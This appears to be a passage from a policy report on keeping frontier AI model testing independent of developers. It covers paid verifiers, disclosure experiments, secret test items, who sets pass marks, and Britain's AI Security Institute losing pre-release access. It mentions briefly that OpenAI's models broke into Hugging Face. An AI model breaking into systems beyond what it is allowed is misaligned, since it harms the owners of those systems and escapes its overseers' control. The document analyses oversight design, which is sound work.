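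The official had a point that the companies can slow down, since nothing prevents a developer from delaying its own model. But each company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up, which is one reason several of them have asked for a rule that binds everyone. Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the companies' decisions must serve the public interest.

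Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Like losing bidders who protest a procurement decision, rivals have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. They also have a commercial reason to exaggerate faults, and they would learn a lot about an unreleased product. Curi reports that some people thought the idea unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. Companies that test each other repeatedly might also become lenient, expecting the same in return.

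Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing can't change what companies do without other tools. She wanted standards for measurement, a way to tell the right people about failed checks, a duty to fix the faults and a clear statement of who is responsible for what. She cited finance and aviation, where third-party assessments have repeatedly fallen short. Her points don't depend on who runs the testing body, so they apply equally to a government one.

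### Evaluators that the developer chooses and pays

Another group of proposals would have governments set the goals and competing private firms do the checking. Hadfield and Clark describe "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and each developer must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy in 2025, has argued for a version he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit, has turned the idea into a model bill. The licensed firms are often called independent verification organisations.

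Supporters say that officials understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and that rules fixed in advance go out of date. They add that private verifiers work closer to the technology, and that competition should push them to find better and cheaper tests. The approach is meant to use the industry's knowledge without letting a developer write its own rules.

The idea has reached several legislatures. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded a developer from some lawsuits if it met the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. The bill failed in 2026. That year, Connecticut passed a law that lets a state department approve up to five verifiers in a pilot. Their certificates will help companies in court but won't fully protect them. Virginia has ordered a study. Fathom (2026) welcomed the federal FRONTIER Act as the most complete framework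 yet for independent verification. Fathom was praising a version of its own idea, so its approval is weak evidence that the bill is strict enough.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier that fails a model may lose the client, which gives it a reason to be lenient. If four out of five verifiers are strict, every developer whose model might fail has a reason to hire the fifth, and the other four will be under pressure to relax their standards. Developers will also look harder for a lenient verifier if a certificate blocks lawsuits than if it only helps in court.

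In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government can hold a verifier accountable for results and withdraw its licence. That safeguard works if officials can tell a lenient verifier from a strict one. For common failures, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, they could compare complaints about models that different verifiers had approved. For catastrophes, they would have almost no record to compare and would need to run their own tests on a sample of certified models. Those tests would require much of the expertise that officials turned to private verifiers for lack of.

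A field experiment in India suggests that the way auditors are paid makes a large difference. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

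Random assignment and central payment could work for AI, but only if there are enough qualified evaluators. Rechecking also requires results that a second tester can reproduce, and AI evaluations depend much more than air samples do on the settings the tester picks. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment and how much from rechecking.

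American accounting law offers a less drastic remedy. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, a publicly traded company still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires the auditor. A public board inspects auditors' work, and the law limits the consulting they may sell to companies they audit. Neither Germer nor AI Frontiers thinks the current AI proposals do enough to separate developers from the bodies that would judge them.

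AI Frontiers proposes replacing auditors paid by developers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk must pay for the damage, so it has a financial reason to inspect carefully and charge more for dangerous models. Developers could still shop for the cheapest policy, but a careless insurer would lose money, which a careless auditor might not.

Insurance is weakest against the harms that most worry frontier regulators. Insurers price car accidents from millions of past claims, but they have no such data for an AI-assisted biological attack. The losses might also exceed the insurer's capital, and beyond that limit the insurer has no more reason to be careful than the developer does. Insurance therefore looks better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to catastrophes, unless the government covers the largest losses and sets conditions for doing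 so.

### The dispute over METR

METR, the independent evaluator that helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, says it takes no money from frontier developers. But in September 2026 critics questioned its independence because of its staff's personal ties. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Critics also pointed to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI.

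A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The dates support this, since the investigators published their account on 26 August and news of the appointment came on 9 September. But this doesn't establish whether Christiano and OpenAI were already discussing the post during the investigation. Under US rules for company auditors, a person working on an audit generally can't have a spouse on the client's board. METR could adopt a similar rule and keep the investigator married to Christiano off future work on OpenAI, while the rest of its staff continued.

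AI companies and safety officials replied more generally that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to judge its models. Governments make the same argument from expertise when they consult developers. Expertise is a good reason to hire former employees, but a weaker reason to have them assess their former employer straight away.

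Some White House officials and AI executives also think that existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. One proposed alternative, the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, has ties too, because it tests AI systems for paying clients. A former Trump adviser suggested the well-known programmer John Carmack, who would have to do alone a job that METR's whole staff do only in part. Nobody in the dispute has shown that a personal tie changed a finding, and Curi reports no claim that the account of the Hugging Face incident was wrong.

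### Would such laws hold back cheaper rivals?

Critics attribute the companies' interest in regulation to commercial motives. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that large US developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. A costly safety law could help these developers by making cheap models harder to offer.

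The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that their bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models, so it would burden the leaders most. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". That reply addresses the complaint made on behalf of small American companies, at least until those companies grow into the higher tiers.

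The timing fits some companies better than others. Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047 in August 2024, months before the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model made cheap rivals a pressing concern in early 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the Senate in May 2023 to create a federal agency to license and test powerful models. But OpenAI later opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, and it backed a federal mandate for third-party audits only in 2026, when competition from cheap rivals was much stronger. By then, the Hugging Face break-in had also given the company other reasons to support stricter rules.

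Audits alone would do little against Chinese competitors. They would raise costs for American developers, while a foreign company that only publishes its model for download might never hire an evaluator, so its price advantage would grow. The leading developers would gain only if the law also stopped American businesses from hosting or using models that no approved evaluator had checked. Such a clause could have a real safety purpose, because an unchecked model may be dangerous whoever made it, but it would also protect the companies able to pay for the check.

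## Does it help to disclose who advised on a rule?

A disclosure rule could have made Anthropic's draft bill public without a leak. Such a rule imposes little burden, and because it bars nobody from advising, officials can keep using what companies know. Whether disclosure also makes the rules companies advise on fairer depends on what officials publish and who can act on it.

### What an agency could publish

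Suppose an agency is writing a protocol to test whether models can hack computer systems, and a developer asks the agency to allow two hours per task instead of ten. The table lists what the agency could disclose, from least to most useful.

| Disclosure | What outsiders would learn in this example |
|---|---|
| That a meeting took place | The agency met a developer in March |
| Who attended | Three of the developer's engineers came, and nobody from a rival company or a university |
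| What the adviser submitted | A memo asks for a two-hour limit to save computing costs |
| Whose words are in the final text | The two-hour limit comes from that memo |
| What the adviser stood to gain | The developer's model completes 20 of 100 tasks in two hours and 55 in ten, and 50 counts as dangerous |

A rival that hears about the meeting can ask for its own, and a researcher who reads the memo can dispute the argument about costs. But only the developer's scores show that the time limit decides whether its model passes. Those scores are also the hardest to get, because the developer may have run the tasks in private. The agency would have to require the results before considering the advice.

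### American advisory committees

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 covers groups that an agency sets up or controls to get their joint advice. The current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), date from last December. Before a committee can meet, the agency must file a charter with Congress stating the committee's purpose, its cost and the expertise it needs. Membership must be "fairly balanced", so the agency should consider which groups the committee's advice might affect. The Act generally opens meetings to the public. Under the 2001 version of the rules, agencies had to announce meetings at least 15 days ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*.

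An agency that wanted developers' help with a protocol could set up such a committee. It could also get the same help without one, because the rules exclude many kinds of meeting from the Act, including:

- a meeting with one person, or a roundtable where each guest gives an individual view;
- a small group of experts that doesn't meet regularly or make joint recommendations;
- a meeting with a trade association that already has a position;
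- a meeting where the agency explains its own views or helps companies write guidance for themselves;
- a committee that a private body created and runs.

The Act's requirements generally don't apply to subcommittees either if they report only to the parent committee. A developer's engineers could therefore draft a protocol in a closed subcommittee, and the parent committee could discuss it in public afterwards. The government could probably argue that it was explaining its own views at the White House meeting of 4 August, where officials took companies through the testing framework.

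Without these exceptions, an official who wanted to ask a few engineers about a software fault might have to file a charter first. But the exceptions depend on how the advice is given, which matters much less than its effect. If five developers separately tell an agency that two hours is plenty, they may have as much influence as a committee that recommends it, and FACA doesn't require the agency to publish what they said.

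An agency can also set up a formal board and exempt it from FACA. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security created an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. Its 22 members included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Federal News Network's *DHS fills out AI safety board with big tech execs*. The secretary exempted the board from FACA, citing the "sensitive nature of the subject matter". The public knew who the advisers were but had no right under FACA to attend their meetings. In March 2025 the government abolished the board in the department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

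Outsiders can sue over an unbalanced committee. According to Law360's *Nonprofits Say Pentagon Group Flouts Transparency Law*, watchdog groups have asked a federal judge to strike down a Pentagon committee on the "future of warfare". They accuse officials of breaking a transparency law by filling the committee with people who share the officials' views and contractors who have conflicts of interest. A cautious official might decide that holding separate meetings is safer than forming a committee.

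### Dockets, registers and footprints

A public docket is the online file where an agency posts a proposed rule and the comments on it, so anyone can compare a company's request with the final rule. But Tran and colleagues had to use freedom-of-information requests to get 146 comments on AI consultations that agencies had not made public.

A bigger gap is that the comment period starts only after the agency has a proposal. For the Environmental Protection Agency's air pollution standards, *Rulemaking in the Shade* counted an average of 84 informal communications per rule from industry and 0.7 from public interest groups before the proposal. That is about 120 to 1, lower than the 170 to 1 that Senator Warren quoted. The agency also revised about 70 percent of the rules after finishing them, on average more than four times each, so a record that stops at the final text misses later changes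 too.

Murphy (2014) proposed that agencies promptly publish, in searchable form, any communication that bears directly on the merits of a possible rule, even before they announce the rule. Public interest groups could then respond before officials had settled on a policy. Murphy accepted that this would not correct the imbalance of resources and doubted that anything realistically could.

People can request unpublished documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but this has achieved little for those trying to read the White House framework. On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The accompanying index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.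 The government cited three exemptions for it, covering classified information, information protected by other laws, and the government's internal deliberations. The exemption for internal deliberations is hard to reconcile with the fact that officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August.

Organisations that lobby EU institutions list their interests, clients and spending in the EU's public Transparency Register. Senior Commission officials also publish their meetings with lobbyists. These records show fairly well who met the Commission's leadership, but much of the work on AI rules happened in private standards bodies and in working groups chaired by independent experts. The spending figures cover all of a company's EU lobbying, so they don't show which clause it was trying to change.

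A "legislative footprint" is a list, attached to a law, of the outsiders who contributed to it. The European Parliament requires the member leading its work on a law to attach one. The list gives only names, so a reader can learn that a company offered its views but not what they were. Campaigners would learn more from a footprint that gave the source of each change. For the European code, it might have shown whether Google and Microsoft's papers were the reason the drafters made checks for discrimination optional. Such a footprint would be difficult to compile honestly, because a drafter who heard the same suggestion from a company, a professor and a ministry could credit any of them.

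### What happens when advisers declare a conflict

Disclosure is supposed to help people adjust for an adviser's interests. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether it does, using jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The 147 participants were students. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more the closer their estimates were to its value. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

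Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when it was too high. Half of the reports in the conflicted groups included a note to the estimator, in large type, on how the adviser was paid. The jars held an average of $18.16.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Hidden conflict | Declared conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
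| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's average pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed suggested about $7 more than they privately thought a jar was worth, compared with about $3 more when the conflict was hidden. Estimators who read the warning moved about $2.50 further from the advice than those who didn't, which was not enough to offset the $4 rise in the advice. Their errors were significantly larger, and their pay fell, though the difference in pay narrowly missed statistical significance.

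Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated more because they expected the estimator to discount their advice, and others because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

The jar experiment was a flawed test because most people undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. When advisers declared a conflict, the average estimate was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were less accurate. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports a second experiment that avoided this problem by asking 261 people to estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested an average of $236,137 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they declared it. Estimators who were warned of the conflict discounted the advice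 significantly, but they still earned less than those who were not warned.

Later experiments had mixed results. A direct replication of the house study again found that disclosure made the advice more biased, but found little evidence that it changed how estimators responded. In the two studies combined, estimators were still financially worse off with disclosure. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, by contrast, advisers did not think deception was more acceptable after a warning, and did not expect the warning to change the listener's decision much. An experiment on financial advice found that disclosure harmed the adviser and not the client.

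Disclosure reduced bias in some experiments where advisers had a reputation to protect, where listeners could punish them, or where they followed a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these studies made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. For example, advisers knew the range of possible answers, and some recommended a number outside it. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but his objection matters for AI tests. A developer that recommends a two-hour limit isn't lying, because computing is expensive and its engineers may sincerely think two hours is enough. It would be hard to prove that the advice was biased, let alone punish it.

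Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice games for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers stood to gain if the person picked the worse game. When those advisers recommended it, 52 percent of people who didn't know about the conflict complied, compared with 81 percent of those whose adviser disclosed it. People who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable implying that the adviser was corrupt. An official who depends on a developer for access to unreleased models has a stronger reason to avoid offending it.

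How officials learn of a conflict can therefore matter. In the dice experiments, people were less likely to follow the bad advice when they heard about the conflict from someone else, chose in private, or had time to think. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice more when the adviser also said that the law required the disclosure, perhaps because the disclosure no longer looked like a sign of honesty. An agency could apply both findings by having its ethics office tell drafters about an adviser's interests, under a rule that covers every adviser.

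An independent second opinion also helps, but only in narrow conditions. In a later study by the house researchers, people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. On closer analysis, this worked only when both advisers' interests were disclosed, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and the two opinions arrived together. An agency that commissions an independent review months after a developer's draft would not meet the last condition.

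People can also discount disclosed advice too much. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, ran six experiments with 1,766 people in which the adviser gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict of interest. They call the resulting damage to the relationship a "disclosure penalty". Officials who distrust every suggestion from a developer may reject a correction that would improve the test.

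Unlike the students guessing at coins in the experiments, officials writing a protocol can take months, consult other experts and run the test themselves. The experiments are therefore better evidence about an official with little time and no independent information than about a well-staffed testing office.

### When openness produces too much information

Publishing everything can also make it harder for smaller groups to take part. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) argues that American open-government reforms since the 1970s unintentionally had this effect. The law requires agencies to consider every comment on a proposed rule, but does not require commenters to be brief or clear. Knowledgeable interest groups can therefore send a constant stream of letters, technical memos, comments and petitions. Smaller groups can't keep up with it all, so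 they drop out, and the agency hears mostly from those who remain.

Wagner calls this "information capture", in which a party gains control over a rule through excessive information and the time and money needed to deal with it. It can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure and the company isn't trying to manipulate them. For an AI test, a conscientious developer might send an agency thousands of transcripts of its model at work, all relevant to how the test should be scored. A consumer group would have no practical way to check them.

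Wagner's argument is based on rules about pollution and toxic substances. Tran and colleagues found low citation rates in business comments, but that doesn't settle whether Wagner's argument applies to AI. They compared comments of equal length, and companies could still submit far more material overall.

She proposes filtering information rather than hiding it. She suggests that courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups took an active part in making the rule, and that agencies appoint advocates for unrepresented interests. She would also let officials work out an early policy away from outside pressure. A testing office could similarly limit each proposal to one page covering the requested change, the reason for it and its effect on the adviser's own model, with the data attached.

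Disclosure may also make companies less frank. A developer might not tell an agency about a weakness in its safeguards if it expects its memo to be published the next day. An agency can partly solve this by publishing the wording the developer requested and withholding dangerous details. The agency then has to decide which details are dangerous, and the developer may disagree.

### What a published record can change

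Disclosure is more useful when people outside the agency can check the advice. The estimators in the coin experiment had nobody to do this for them. Campaigners could partly check Google and Microsoft's papers on the European code. In the hacking example, a rival developer or an independent evaluator could run the tasks at both time limits and show the agency how much the limit affects the results.

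Disclosure can also change what companies ask for. Loewenstein and colleagues note that successful health and safety warnings have usually worked because the party that had to disclose changed its behaviour, and less because of how the public responded. A developer might drop its request for a two-hour limit if the request would appear beside its model's scores. Or it might look for a way to avoid disclosure. Cain warns that advisers will sometimes go to considerable expense to avoid meeting the technical conditions that require disclosure, and FACA's exceptions make that cheap.

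Disclosure won't change the pass mark unless someone with authority acts on it. Publishing the memo would not change the two-hour limit, and the people most at risk from a dangerous model may lack the money or expertise to press for a change.

The developer also keeps what it learned while advising. An engineer who has spent six months in drafting sessions knows which tests the agency rejected, how strictly officials interpret each clause and what they may add next. A rival reading an attendance list learns only that the engineer was there. It would learn much more from full minutes, but if the agency publishes them with the final rule, the developer will already have had six months to prepare its model.

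## Can everyone be given the same information, and when should a developer be kept out?

An agency writing AI rules could treat a developer that advises it much as a European public buyer treats a bidder that has advised it. The agency would share what the developer learned with other developers, give them time to use it, and exclude the adviser only as a last resort. This suits a standard or a code of practice, which still works if every developer reads it early. It doesn't suit a test, because the agency has to keep some of what it knows secret.

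### Applying the procurement steps to a test

An agency that asks a developer to help write a test should record, from the first meeting, which drafts, test items and scoring rules the developer's staff see. It may not be able to reconstruct this later, as the US Air Force found when nobody had noted what a subcontractor's employee saw on his site visits.

The European rule, *Prior involvement of candidates or tenderers*, covers information that passes in either direction, so the record should include what officials tell the developer. Hearing from an official that the agency has dropped a whole category of questions may help a developer more than seeing a few sample questions.

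The agency then publishes the record, apart from the live test items, and gives other developers time to respond. The adviser keeps some of its head start, but this matters less once everyone has had time to retrain a model. However, models released during that wait face no official test. An agency that publishes each change within days can set a shorter deadline.

Before acting against the adviser, the agency should let it argue that it gained nothing. The agency can check this more directly than a public buyer can, by running the adviser's model on the items the adviser's staff saw and on new items of the same kind, then comparing the scores. A much higher score on the items the staff saw suggests that advising helped, though the new items may simply be harder. Epoch AI's similar comparison for FrontierMath was hard to interpret for that reason.

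Excluding a developer is the last resort. For a test, exclusion means replacing the items the developer saw and keeping its staff away from the new ones, while still testing its model.

### An invented example

A hypothetical agency tests how easily people can trick AI models into helping with a cyberattack. It tries 100 tricks on each model, and the model's score is the number it resists. A model needs 85 to pass. Four developers, A, B, C and D, have models that would score 78, 80, 76 and 70 on unfamiliar tricks, so a sound test would fail all four. But A advised the agency on the test, and knowing the tricks adds 9 points to its model's score.

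| What the agency does | A | B | C | D | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87 | 80 | 76 | 70 | A |
| Discloses that A advised | 87 | 80 | 76 | 70 | A |
| Shares the tricks with everyone | 87 | 89 | 85 | 79 | A, B and C |
| Uses tricks that nobody has seen | 78 | 80 | 76 | 70 | Nobody |
| Uses unseen tricks, but lowers the pass mark to 75 | 78 | 80 | 76 | 70 | A, B and C |

If the agency does nothing, A passes and B fails, although B has the better model. Disclosure gives outsiders a reason to distrust A's score of 87, but A still passes.

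Sharing the tricks puts B ahead of A again and leaves B and C with little reason to complain. But it also makes the test easier. If every developer gains 9 points, a pass mark of 85 lets through any model that would score 76 on new tricks, and criminals will invent new tricks. The example also assumes that everyone gains equally, but a company with more engineers might gain more from the same information.

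Testing with unseen tricks gives the right result. But suppose that A proposes a pass mark of 75, arguing correctly that no current model can reach 85. The same three models then pass as when everyone knew the tricks. A can benefit without having seen any test items, because it only needs to know roughly how its own model would score. B and C won't object, since they pass too, and D fails at either mark. A model that scores 75 falls for 25 tricks in 100, while one that scores 85 falls for 15, so the lower mark admits models that criminals can fool two-thirds more often.

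Keeping test items secret stops one developer from gaining an advantage over the others, but it doesn't prevent a low pass mark, which can suit most of the developers at once. To keep the test strict enough to protect the public, the agency needs someone with no stake in the result to set the pass mark.

A mark of 75 might still be the better choice. The original 85 was also a judgement, and a mark that no model can reach might keep useful products off the market for a small gain in safety. But A shouldn't make that choice, because it depends on how much harm people will accept in return for those products.

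### What to publish and what to keep secret

School examiners publish the syllabus and old papers but not this year's questions. A testing agency can likewise publish what it tests, the format, the scoring rules, the pass mark, a few sample items and its software. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gives away its evaluation framework, Inspect, and that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. A developer that never advised the agency can then build practice tests in the official format.

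Giving every developer the test's format and pass mark removes the part of the advantage that a developer that advised on the test gets from knowing how it works. But developers will then train for the format, which a real attacker won't follow. Publishing the pass mark also shows a developer where it can stop improving.

Open software doesn't make everyone equal either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry standard, and they expect British evaluation firms to gain "a distinct advantage" from working with the team that refines it. They mean this as a benefit to the British economy, but a foreign evaluator would see it as the head start that procurement law tries to remove.

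Developers should not see any of the test items that count toward the results. Paskov and colleagues warn that benchmarks may become less reliable over time as their items leak into training data. They want evidence that a model hasn't trained on the test, and assurance that its developer didn't use the test data or methods to build it. The second condition would also rule out using a test to guide research, which was the worry about OpenAI and FrontierMath.

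Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, so a test that few outsiders can read could keep errors like FrontierMath's for years. Paskov and colleagues also want evaluations that others can reproduce, which means releasing the data and code securely. An agency could share its test questions with one or two foreign testing institutes, though each extra copy makes a leak more likely.

Running the test can also reveal its contents to the developer. If a model runs on its developer's computers, every test item passes through them, and the developer could keep a copy. The agency can forbid copying by contract or run the model on its own machines, though some developers may refuse to send the model. Paskov and colleagues suggest software that lets an outsider test a model without either side learning more than it needs to. Otherwise, the agency has to treat every item it sends as used.

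Replacing the items regularly limits the damage from leaks, but good items are expensive to write, and a new set may be easier or harder than the last. Luck also matters more when the items change. A model that resists 78 percent of tricks on average would resist at least 85 percent of a fresh set of 100 about one time in 20, and of a fresh set of 50 about one time in nine. If its developer could try ten fresh sets of 100 and keep the best result, the chance of reaching 85 percent would rise to about 40 percent. An agency that rotates its items should therefore limit retakes, or it will repeat the problem that Singh and colleagues found with private testing on Chatbot Arena.

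The agency can publish test items once it retires them. Outsiders can then look for errors, and a developer that failed can check whether it deserved to fail. The agency can never publish some items, because a trick that works on one model may work on others that people still use.

The agency can also limit developers to one stage of the work. At the start, they could advise on what can go wrong with a model and how to get its best performance, and officials could then write the test items without them. The agency would still benefit from much of the developers' knowledge, but the people most likely to notice a broken item wouldn't see it until the agency retired it. A developer could also steer its advice towards the kinds of tricks its model already resists, so the agency should consult several developers and some outsiders.

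### Who should set the pass mark?

Developers can give evidence about a pass mark without having a vote on it. The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes this distinction in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, and the committee wants research, innovation and academic institutions to inform those decisions. The report lists undefined risk thresholds as the first of ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety.

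The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* counts thresholds among the technical details and favours delegating technical decisions. Both positions are partly right. It takes expertise to work out what a score means, for example that a model scoring 75 will fall for one trick in four and that a typical criminal gang could find such a trick in an afternoon. But whether that risk is acceptable is a political question. Specialists could publish estimates of the harm at several possible thresholds, and a minister or an independent board could then choose one and explain the choice.

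If the agency sets the pass mark before anyone runs the test, officials can't adjust it to help a favoured developer pass. Without scores to guide them, they may set it badly, but they can correct it later if they publish their reasons. The agency should also get the developers' private results before it hears their views on the pass mark.

Recusal, which means stepping aside from a decision in which one has an interest, works best when the decision concerns one company. If a panel is deciding whether one developer's model passed, that developer's staff can leave and the others can decide. But setting the pass mark affects every frontier developer, so all of their staff would have to leave, and it is simpler not to give them a vote.

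A cooling-off period bars people from moving directly between advising and work that benefits from it. Without one, an engineer on loan to the agency may return to the company and use detailed knowledge of test items still in use. A confidentiality agreement helps, but it would have to bind the company too. US procurement law bars a firm that writes a specification from supplying the product for a limited period. Similarly, an agency could keep the engineer off work related to the test until it retires the items the engineer saw. If it rotates items every six months, the restriction would be short.

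A longer ban would be harder on the engineer, because AI changes so quickly that a year away from frontier work is a serious loss. Government pay is already lower, so a strict rule might discourage the people an agency wants to borrow.

The public body that runs the tests may also need to be separate from the one that enforces the rules. The Tony Blair Institute argues that Britain's AI Security Institute should be independent and should not become a regulator, because becoming one would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. Developers may be more open with testers who can't fine them, but a tester without powers can't make anyone respond to a bad result. The government could solve this by having the institute run the tests and giving another body the power to act on the findings.

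Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a further division of work, in which the institute would help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them. That would stop the institute from approving firms against its own requirements. But they also want the institute to help British firms grow in a market that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That goal might make it awkward for the institute to set requirements that most British firms would fail.

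### A presumption against drafting one's own test

A rebuttable presumption is a default rule that someone can overturn with evidence. Under one version, a developer could not draft a test for its own models unless the agency showed a good reason to let it. Unlike the Belgian ban in Fabricom, the presumption gives the developer a chance to make its case. It also settles who loses when the evidence is unclear, a question the European Court left open.

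The agency might overturn the presumption by showing that nobody else has the necessary knowledge, that officials will replace every item the developer writes, and that someone else will set the pass mark. It should have to publish these reasons. Otherwise an agency short of staff could always say nobody else was available, and the exception would become normal practice.

How easily an agency can overturn the presumption should depend on what the developer wants to write. A developer often knows best how to run its model, so an agency should easily be able to let it draft that part of a protocol. The developer should rarely write live test items and almost never set the pass mark.

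One objection is that governments can't find enough experts of their own, but Britain's experience suggests that this is partly a matter of effort. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has attracted top technical talent despite paying less than private companies, and that its tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Smaller countries may struggle to copy this, although ten have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Those that can't could use another institute's tests.

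A harder objection to keeping developers out is that officials who don't know how to get the best out of a model may report that it is harmless when it isn't. An agency can reduce this risk by asking each developer for its recommended settings, then checking on retired test questions whether other settings produce a higher score. It should check most carefully on tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score benefits the developer. This takes more staff and time than letting the developer run the test. The agency should do the extra work for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, but could reasonably skip it for minor ones.

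The presumption should also cover private evaluators that developers choose and pay, the arrangement AI Frontiers criticises. Otherwise a developer could get the test it wants by hiring someone else to draft it.

### When British testers lost access

An agency with its own experts, secret test items and an independent pass mark still needs a model to test. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand one and relies on developers to provide models voluntarily. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that on 8 July 2026 Narayan told Parliament the institute was already getting recent frontier models before release. He said legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but he announced no mandatory testing.

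On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The institute hadn't received it for testing, although similar American organisations had. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the exclusion raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models.

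Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to the British testers until US agencies had examined them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers the same report. Early coverage of the Mythos case described Anthropic as declining to take part, but in light of the report, the company may have been doing what its government asked.

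The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible, and OpenAI declined to comment (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), so it isn't clear whether OpenAI withheld anything.

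The US reversed its request on 11 October, according to the Telegraph, 17 days after Politico's report. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. The next day the British government said its institute would keep testing models before release. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" that testing would continue, but said a country that relies on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

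None of these reports suggests that a developer withheld a model to punish a strict tester or get an easier test. The developers' home government caused the problem, and the British institute had apparently done nothing to provoke it. The episode is poor evidence of capture, but it is good evidence that testers depend on developers' cooperation. Britain has what Bloomberg calls the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and it still lost access to new ones because of a request that no law required anyone to obey. A developer could withdraw its cooperation just as easily. Officials who know this have a reason to avoid a dispute over a pass mark, even if the developer never threatens them.

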